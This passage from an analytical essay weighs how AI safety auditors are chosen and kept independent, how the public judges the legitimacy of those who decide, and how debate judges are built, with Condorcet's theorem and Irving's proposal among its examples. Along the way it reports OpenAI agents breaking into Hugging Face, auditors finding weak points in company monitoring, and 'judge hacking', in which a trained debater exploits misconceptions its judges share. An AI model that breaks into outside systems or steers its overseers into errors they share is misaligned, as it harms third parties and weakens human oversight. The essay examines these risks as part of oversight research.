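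METR's most critical recent review came out five days after the announcement but was conducted under older terms. For the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

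Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version of the report included examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

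In November, METR published a more thorough investigation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

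Readers of the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), may have to take a lot on trust. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

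Outside review can still change what a company publishes. In May, METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR then published its original review alongside an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. It included an appendix on how its two reviews differed, so anyone could see what had changed after Anthropic responded.

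### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the programme that followed, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies what happens inside AI models. Each has a limited task. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities.

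*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an auditor's terms. It describes six weeks of on-site work by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, to review how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides devices, workspace and computing power. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI turned down and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

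Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert the company's control over them. Apollo will publish two reports. According to terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees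 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, under a legal duty | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator |
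| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central pool | The plant, under a legal duty | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Anthropic shared its internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
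| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce takes no payment | OpenAI | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

METR and Transluce have dealt with the problem of payment, but the companies still choose them and decide what they see. This can create an incentive much like the Gujarat auditors' need for repeat business. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that has broader access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much Transluce sees in the second assessment.

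Researchers have also complained that the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news may prefer to stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

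Goodfire differs from the other three because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the reported price shows how much an AI company may be able to offer the people who assess it.

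### Independence and competence in European law

The European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects the members, so the companies they examine have no say. Members must have up-to-date expertise in AI and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. Each member must publish a declaration of interests, and the Commission's AI Office must manage any conflicts.

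The panel can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, outside assessors see what the company agrees to show them.

The European condition is also stricter than Anthropic's, which concerns only an evaluator's ties to the company under evaluation. A researcher employed by one AI company could meet Anthropic's standard when assessing another, but could not sit on the European panel. A few companies hold much of the knowledge about the most capable models, so the stricter rule excludes many of the people who know these models best. The Commission's power to demand access partly makes up for this, but panel members still have to know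 what to ask for.

The Act requires less independence of people who supervise AI systems in daily use. Organisations that use high-risk systems, for instance to sort job applications, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 also requires that these people be able to stay aware of automation bias. But they don't have to be independent of the organisation, and in practice most will be its employees. An employer who has just bought an expensive system may not welcome staff who keep overruling it. Requiring that supervisors have authority gives them some protection, but less than working for an outside employer would.

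### Inside knowledge and dependence

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only a finished model will miss important risks. Companies use models internally long before release, and a model may cause harm during that use. Some risks depend less on the model than on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final model to have revealed it.

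Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was becoming an embedded evaluator at the time, but METR's work supports it. According to METR's summaries, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. The companies' own staff had presumably missed these weaknesses, and outsiders without access could not have looked for them.

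SE Gyges takes the opposite view in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is neither independent nor large enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw by that standard.

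METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that Anthropic hasn't simply captured it, but a mildly biased auditor would still report serious problems, only in gentler terms or less often. Measuring the bias would require knowing what the same people would have written without the ties. Murrie and colleagues' deception and the Gujarat experiment made that kind of comparison possible. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction, because people who join an AI safety organisation probably worry more than average about AI and may read ambiguous evidence as alarming.

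The bias-and-noise model gives a rough idea of how much dependence to accept in exchange for inside access. If access halves an auditor's noise from 2 to 1, a dependent insider is more accurate than an unbiased outsider as long as the insider's bias is below √3, or about 1.73. But the model uses squared error, which treats a false alarm and a false reassurance of the same size as equally bad, and false reassurance is worse when an AI system might be dangerous.

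An auditor's dependence on a company also affects how much weight readers should give its clearances and warnings. Suppose a lenient auditor clears 90% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, while a strict auditor clears 60% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, clearance from the lenient auditor multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while clearance from the strict one multiplies them by 6. A warning from the lenient auditor multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 6, while one from the strict auditor multiplies them by only 2.25. Someone who suspects METR of being too close to Anthropic should therefore give more weight to its criticism of the risk report than to its agreement that the risk was low. A company that wants its clearance to be convincing has a reason to choose a strict auditor.

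An auditor's independence matters more when evidence is redacted, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the auditor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra warns against building safety standards on judgments that nobody else can examine. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against settled rules, but AI companies rarely make precise, verifiable claims about risk. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same secret evidence. If the evidence is public, other experts, including ones the company would never have hired, can correct a biased reading of it.

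Staff who move between companies and evaluators raise a related problem. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote METR's October review, had earlier run the physics debates at OpenAI. Such experience helps an auditor know where to look, but an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient, and one judging former colleagues may too. OpenAI's programme has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can delay a move, but an auditor's friendships will outlast it. A past job doesn't always make people loyal, though. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions of the company's programme unacceptable.

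A total ban on such moves would leave few people who know how these companies work. Borrowing from the Gujarat experiment may be more practical. A public body or an industry fund could pay evaluators and assign them to companies, choosing at random when several are qualified. It could also give a second team the same evidence for a sample of the conclusions. Two teams from the same small community might share a bias, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than a repeated pollution reading. Their disagreements would still show which conclusions depend on who does the evaluation.

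Some of an auditor's work can also be checked against a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly plant records of misbehaviour in a company's logs and count how many the auditors find and report. That would test their diligence and willingness to deliver bad news, but not their judgment about risks that nobody yet knows how to fake.

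## Whose judgments will the public accept?

Even a careful, independent and correct auditor can have no effect if the public rejects the verdict. In surveys, Americans accept experts more readily than small groups of laypeople, but they can accept a larger lay jury as readily as experts if its members pass a knowledge test and discuss the case. People also accept decisions that a human has barely reviewed, so public acceptance is poor evidence that a judge is good.

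### Impartiality and the right to decide

Being impartial, and being seen as impartial, does not give a judge the right to decide. Everyone knows a coin toss is unbiased, but nobody would let one decide whether the arthritis drug is safe. Conversely, patients may accept a health minister's right to rule on the drug while suspecting the minister of favouring the manufacturer.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked 93 American Facebook users about four ways of deciding which posts to remove: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts, and a "digital jury" of ordinary users. When participants had to name the most impartial, 51% chose the algorithm and only 28% the expert panel. But 34% named the algorithm the least trustworthy, and the expert panel had the highest ratings for legitimacy. Many participants thought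 an algorithm had no agenda of its own, but a quarter doubted that it could understand the subtleties of human language.

Both this study and a larger one by Martel and colleagues draw on the work of the political scientist James Gibson, who measured public support for courts. An institution with enough of this support can survive an unpopular decision. Pan and colleagues give the example of *Bush v. Gore*, in which the US Supreme Court decided a disputed presidential election. The losing side complied quickly, and the Court's standing hardly suffered.

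### Having a say

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began to study procedural justice, or how the procedure for settling a dispute affects people's reactions to the result. They and later researchers found that people accept an unwelcome verdict more readily if they had a chance to present their case and the decision-maker seemed neutral. Researchers have since replicated the finding in North America, Europe and Asia, on matters ranging from injury claims to policing and tax. The court researcher David Rottman, quoted in Court Review, calls a sense of fair process "the strongest predictor by far" of public approval of the courts.

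Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides perceived fairness into how the decision was made, which covers voice and neutrality, and how the decider treated people, which covers trust and respect. Treatment may matter more for courts. According to *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, their legitimacy depends most on whether people think court judges are trustworthy and care about the public, and less on voice and neutrality. If the same is true of AI oversight, showing that judges have no conflicts of interest will not be enough to win public acceptance.

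Researchers disagree about why having a voice helps. The original explanation was that it gives people a sense of control over the procedure. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) suggests that people who have a say expect to get what they want. If so, some of their goodwill might disappear when they lose.

Much of this research concerns people who dealt with the authorities directly. *What is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) drew on interviews with 652 people who had recent experience of the police or courts. Most people have no such direct part in AI oversight. In a debate, only the AI systems argue, not the people whom the verdict affects. Organisers could let the public comment on the standard that judges will apply, but they might win nearly as much acceptance by listening politely and changing nothing as by acting on the comments.

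### Experts, lay juries and algorithms

Pan and colleagues expected the digital jury to score higher than the expert panel, because a jury represents ordinary users. They showed each participant four posts from a set of nine that divided opinion. For each post, they told the participant which of the four processes had reviewed it and whether that process had removed it or left it up. In fact, the researchers had chosen both at random. Participants then answered five questions about each process, such as whether they trusted it and whether it should have the authority to decide. The combined scale spanned 20 points.

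The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. It also scored 1.0 point higher than the contractors, but that difference was not significant. About 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% worried that nobody had vetted them properly. Many participants recognised that the expert panel and the jury were more independent of the platform, and a quarter thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda. But only 8% of those who chose the expert panel as the most impartial process gave its independence as a reason. The public may therefore give auditors little credit for being independent, but could still trust them less if they obviously lack independence.

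Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who had made it. Ratings differed by about 7.4 points between participants who agreed most and those who agreed least, four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. Disagreement seemed to lower ratings of the expert panel about as much as ratings of the other processes, although the study was too small to rule out a difference. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, a survey experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, also found that agreement with the outcome had the most consistent effect on legitimacy.

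*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with a jury's decision. Each participant rated the legitimacy of 20 possible juries for deciding whether online content was "harmfully misleading". The juries differed in who sat on them and whether members discussed the content. Lay juries also differed in size and in whether members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. The table shows average legitimacy ratings, from 1 to 7, partly calculated from the estimated differences between juries.

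| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three domain experts, with discussion | 4.33 |
| Nationally representative jury of 30, with test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Three domain experts, no discussion | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30, with test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Three professional fact-checkers, no discussion | 4.14 |
| Three journalists, no discussion | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury of three, no test or discussion | 3.61 |
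| Nationally representative jury of three, no test or discussion | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform, no test or discussion | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin toss | 2.78 |

Lay juries of 30 were rated more legitimate than juries of three, but increasing their size to 3,000 added nothing. The knowledge test also raised legitimacy. Discussion did too for most juries, but it had almost no effect for a politically balanced jury of three who had not taken the test. Representative and balanced juries with all these features were rated as legitimate as domain experts who did not discuss the content. Experts who did discuss it were rated slightly higher, but when participants had to choose between two juries, they picked the best lay juries as often as these experts. The comparison somewhat favours the lay juries, because every expert panel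 had only three members.

People in the study found decisions by the head of the company no more acceptable than a coin toss. They might respond similarly to an AI developer that declares its own model safe, although the study did not cover AI safety.

Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but higher than small lay juries without a test or discussion. They rated the best lay juries above experts who discussed the content, while Democrats preferred the experts. Independents rated the two about equally, at 4.01 and 3.98. Martel and colleagues think Republicans may object to who the experts are, perhaps because they suspect them of political bias. Republicans did not seem to object to knowledge itself, since the test generally raised their ratings of lay juries too. If an oversight scheme needs support from both parties, a large, tested lay jury may be a better choice than a panel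 of experts.

Even so, a good process has limited effect. The weakest and strongest nationally representative juries in the table differ by about 13% of the scale. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the least and most agreement with a decision was about 37%. Martel and colleagues' participants never saw a decision, and a verdict they hated might have mattered more to them than the size of the jury.

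### A human reviewer who hardly reviews

People tend to distrust decisions by algorithms, even good ones. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that the same assessment seemed less fair when people thought an algorithm had made it. Beliefs about accuracy may be part of the reason. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, studied decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and found that such beliefs partly explained the differences in perceived fairness.

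Adding a human can remove this disadvantage. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some read about a decision made by a human, some about one made by an algorithm, and others about one made by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but the difference disappeared when a human had the final say, even if the human's review was minimal.

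The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the research, in which the gap between robot courts and human courts was also smaller among Black participants than among White participants. Both results would make sense if Black liberals had less confidence in human court judges to begin with, but there could be other explanations.

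Suppose an AI system gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors without overturning any correct decisions. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c)

If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a hurried reviewer who catches one error in twenty reduces the error rate to 9.5%, while a careful reviewer who catches half reduces it to 5%. If the public considers both procedures equally fair, the organisation gains no extra acceptance by paying for the careful one. Chen and colleagues warn that nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate, which they call "human-washing".

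Explanations could be misused in a similar way, because an AI system can write plausible reasons for a bad decision as easily as for a good one. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) studied 4,250 people's reactions to public decisions and found that giving reasons made the decisions seem fairer.

A developer's announcement that a human judge checks its AI system is therefore little evidence of how well the judge does it. It would be more useful to report how long judges spend on each case, what share of deliberately planted errors they catch, and how often they overturn correct decisions. The rate at which judges overrule the system is not enough by itself, since someone who overruled it at random could have the same rate. The public may ignore these figures, just as Chen and colleagues' participants ignored how thorough the review was, but a regulator could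 use them to set a minimum standard.

### Questions without an expert answer

Whether the arthritis drug causes heart attacks is a question of fact, and a cardiologist is more likely than most people to answer it correctly. How much risk is worth taking for less pain is a question of value. Suppose one patient thinks a heart attack is 200 times as bad as a year of pain relief is good. For this patient, the drug is worth taking if it adds less than 1/200, or 0.5 percentage points, to the yearly risk of a heart attack. A patient who thinks a heart attack is 50 times as bad would accept up to 2 points. If the drug adds 1 point, the first patient is right to refuse it and the second is right to take it.

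Medical training can help the cardiologist estimate the added risk, but it can't show whether 200 or 50 is the right ratio. The bias-and-noise model measured error as a judgment's distance from a true answer, q. On a question like this there may be no q, so a disagreement between two groups of judges doesn't show that either is wrong. If so, the case for representative judges is stronger, because experts have no special knowledge to weigh against the claim of the people who will live with the decision.

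Experts may also have unusual values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that people with graduate or professional degrees were more likely than others to want AI to be truthful and prudent, and less likely to want it to be polite. If a developer hires specialists to rate a model's answers for accuracy, their ratings may therefore also reflect how polite or prudent they want the model to be.

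### Juries that the developer chooses

When raters disagree about whether a comment is offensive, developers often train the model on the majority's answer, which effectively leaves the decision to whichever group supplied the most raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers should state openly whose judgments count. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment. The developer divides 12 jury seats among groups, for example by giving half to women. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen raters from each group and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

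Gordon and colleagues tested the jury system on ratings, from 0 to 4, of how toxic online comments were. A standard model's predictions were off from individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average, and the error was larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). The jury system's average error was 0.61 and was nearly the same for both groups. A version given only the groups each rater belonged to had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual rater.

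The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The raters in the original data were 74% White, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times that group's share of non-White members. These juries changed about 14% of the verdicts, mainly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual.

The developer still chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a company might use its jury to avoid blame for unpopular decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up so people can challenge it. They describe the method as a form of procedural justice because it concerns the process and doesn't guarantee fair outcomes. But the jurors' votes are only predictions, so no one discusses the case or hears from the people involved, both of which help people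 accept a verdict they dislike.

A cheaper method is to ask a language model to answer as a member of some group would. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that describing the imagined rater in more detail can make the model's answers match real people's answers less closely.

### How much do raters' backgrounds matter?

A representative panel makes a difference only if people from different groups tend to judge differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

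Models that the researchers trained on different groups' ratings also differed by 3.4 to 5 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness. How the researchers handled disagreement among raters seems to have mattered at least as much as which group they chose. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's view.

Other differences are small. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rated how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images. When a woman's score was compared with a man's, the probability that hers was higher was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the ethnic groups that differed most, the probability was 0.57. Age made almost no difference. The gaps narrowed further when participants judged how harmful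 other people would find the images. The researchers had favoured images that divided raters trained in safety policy, so an ordinary set might produce even less disagreement.

Sometimes raters' backgrounds make no visible difference to their judgments. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments on which of two actions was preferable in a given situation. Raters from different demographic groups chose the action that showed a particular trait at similar rates.

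*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing raters who reflect the diversity of the population a model will serve. These results suggest that matching age, gender and ethnicity captures only part of that diversity, because members of the same group often disagree. An organiser who wants a range of opinions on a disputed question could ask candidates for their opinions directly, as Rahman and colleagues did for the COVID-19 debates.

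### When representative judges get the facts wrong

A jury that represents the public also shares its misconceptions. If most people wrongly believed that the arthritis drug was addictive, a representative jury would probably believe it too. A larger jury would not help, because the new members would make the same mistake.

Defenders of representative judges can reply that the jury has authority only over values, and that someone else can supply the facts. Jurors can decide how much risk of addiction is acceptable without working out for themselves whether the drug is addictive. Laypeople can judge some facts too, and Martel and colleagues cite evidence that crowds of them can help identify misinformation. The public also seems to want competent jurors, since the knowledge test raised the ratings of lay juries.

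This reply is weaker when facts and values are hard to separate. To decide whether a post is "harmfully misleading", a jury has to judge both whether it misleads people and how much harm is too much. Values can also affect what people believe about the facts. The court judges in Kahan and colleagues' experiment split along cultural lines over the risks of global warming, which are partly a factual matter. People in such a dispute may sincerely think they disagree only about the evidence. They also have a reason to argue over whether a question is one of fact or value, since that may determine whether experts or the public decide it.

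Knowledge tests can also make a jury less representative. If educated people pass more often and want different things from AI than other people do, the test will change the jury's values as well as improve its knowledge. Organisers could reduce this effect by reserving seats for people with different levels of education and requiring everyone to pass the same test, though those who pass may still differ from others with the same level of education.

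## Is a panel better than a single judge?

A panel can be much more accurate than its members when they make different mistakes, but adding judges doesn't correct a misconception they all share. The few experiments on panels of debate judges show at most small gains over one judge, partly because the members tended to be wrong about the same things.

### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose an odd number n of judges vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

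P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With seven judges who are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are 22.7%, 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%. These add up to 87%. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if p is above one half, but falls towards zero if p is below one half.

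Judges who are right 70% of the time on average can still be right less than half the time on some questions. Suppose each judge is right 82.5% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest because nearly everyone shares the same misconception. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 70%.

| Judges on the panel | Every question equally hard (70%) | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | Ordinary and misleading combined |
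|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82.5% | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 92% | 10% | 76% |
| 7 | 87% | 98% | 3% | 79% |
| 21 | 97% | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 80% |

The combined accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many judges join, because the panel almost always gets the misleading questions wrong. The shared bias in the earlier bias-and-noise model set a similar limit.

The panel of seven is still more accurate than a single judge overall, 79% to 70%, when misleading questions are rare. If more than about 48% of the questions were misleading, the single judge would be more accurate.

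### Judge hacking

A debater trained to win has a reason to make misleading questions common. In the example, a wrong answer fools a single judge 17.5% of the time on an ordinary question and 80% of the time on a misleading one. Against the panel of seven, the figures are 2% and 97%. The debater therefore gains almost nothing from lying on ordinary questions and gains even more from finding a misconception the judges share. A bigger panel of similar judges makes this strategy, called judge hacking, easier to learn because it works almost every time.

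Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, they argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. They also argue that good average accuracy is not enough, because a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards.

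A variation on the example shows how much diversity could help. Suppose a panel has nine judges, three from each of three professions. Each profession has its own misconception, which affects a different fifth of the questions, so every judge is still right 70% of the time. When a question misleads one profession, the other six judges can usually outvote its members, and the majority is right 83% of the time. If all nine judges shared one misconception, the majority would be right on only 2% of the questions it affected. Overall, the mixed panel is right 89% of the time and the uniform panel 80%.

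To beat the mixed panel reliably, a debater would have to find a question that misleads at least two professions at once. Such questions surely exist, and a debater might eventually learn to find them through training. Organisers also need to know which people have different misconceptions, and people who differ in profession, age or politics may still have the same ones.

### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

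Another approach is to change the rules of debate to allow for judges' unknown weaknesses. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns an answer, which may vary each time. Repeating a question removes random errors but not systematic ones, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions that the judge can answer correctly.

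Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which questions those are. In his version of debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule R that marks certain questions, provided that

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when the answers to any ε-fraction of questions are wrong.

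For example, Alice might cite one long trial to argue that the arthritis drug is dangerous. If Bob marks the question of whether that trial was sound, she loses unless she has other evidence, such as hospital records. This protects against a judge who is wrong about the trial, but Alice can also lose when her claim is true, if only one argument supports it.

The choice of μ matters a great deal. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters might steer the debate so that half the questions reaching the judge come from that 1%. The judge would then be wrong half the time, even though the assumption of a 1% error rate on normal questions was true. Organisers can record which questions trained debaters raise and use those as μ, but they must then assume that people are also rarely wrong on these stranger questions.

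Bob's rule would be too long to write down, so Irving borrows the saved copies used in cross-examination. A copy of Bob from near the start of the debate, called Cliff, says whether to reject each answer, starting afresh every time. The organisers test Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff may need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

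In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but many questions for human judges have no known correct answers to check the judges' answers against. Irving replied that researchers could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams with more expertise and time, and use these to estimate ε. That also requires knowing μ, which he admitted is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little, though Irving said this option "isn't amazing".

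The second option sets ε by how much caution the developer can accept. If judges are wrong on 5% of questions but the system stops working once ε exceeds 2%, the developer would choose about 2%, and the protection would no longer hold. The first option is better, but the expert team may share some of the ordinary judges' mistakes, which would make the estimate of ε too low.

Dai also raised the more basic worry that all the questions relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of μ. Questions about the arthritis drug are surely far less than 1% of what people ask, so with an ε of 1%, Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice could never win. Irving's reply did not address this. He also left open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, so his proposal is so far more a precise statement of the problem than a working defence.

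### Human panels after a debate

UK AISI asks in its research agenda whether developers should pool several raters' answers, weighted by confidence, and whether raters should discuss a case before deciding. Carro and colleagues tested both on the 507 people in their experiments with unfamiliar technologies.

They chose ten subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image biological molecules, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements on each. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false version, that the country only funded exploratory research, sounds more likely to someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants first stated their general belief about the subject.

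Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. It also played the adviser in the consultancy experiment. The voting rows in the table come from a later reanalysis.

| Method | Right beforehand | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
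| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, one judge, tested afterwards on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote of three people weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

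For single judges, the 16-point gain from debate was significant (p = 0.028). In debate, about 21% of judges corrected a wrong answer and only 4% abandoned a right one. In consultancy, 20% corrected a wrong answer and 22.5% abandoned a right one, but average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A judge who feels surer after talking to a lone adviser may therefore be no more likely to be right.

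The final accuracies are less impressive than the gain. Judges in the debate experiment happened to start 10 points below those in the consultancy experiment. With 92 and 80 judges, the difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could easily be due to chance, and 57.6% is not significantly better than a coin toss. Judges who began with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. The stronger evidence for debate is that few judges gave up correct answers.

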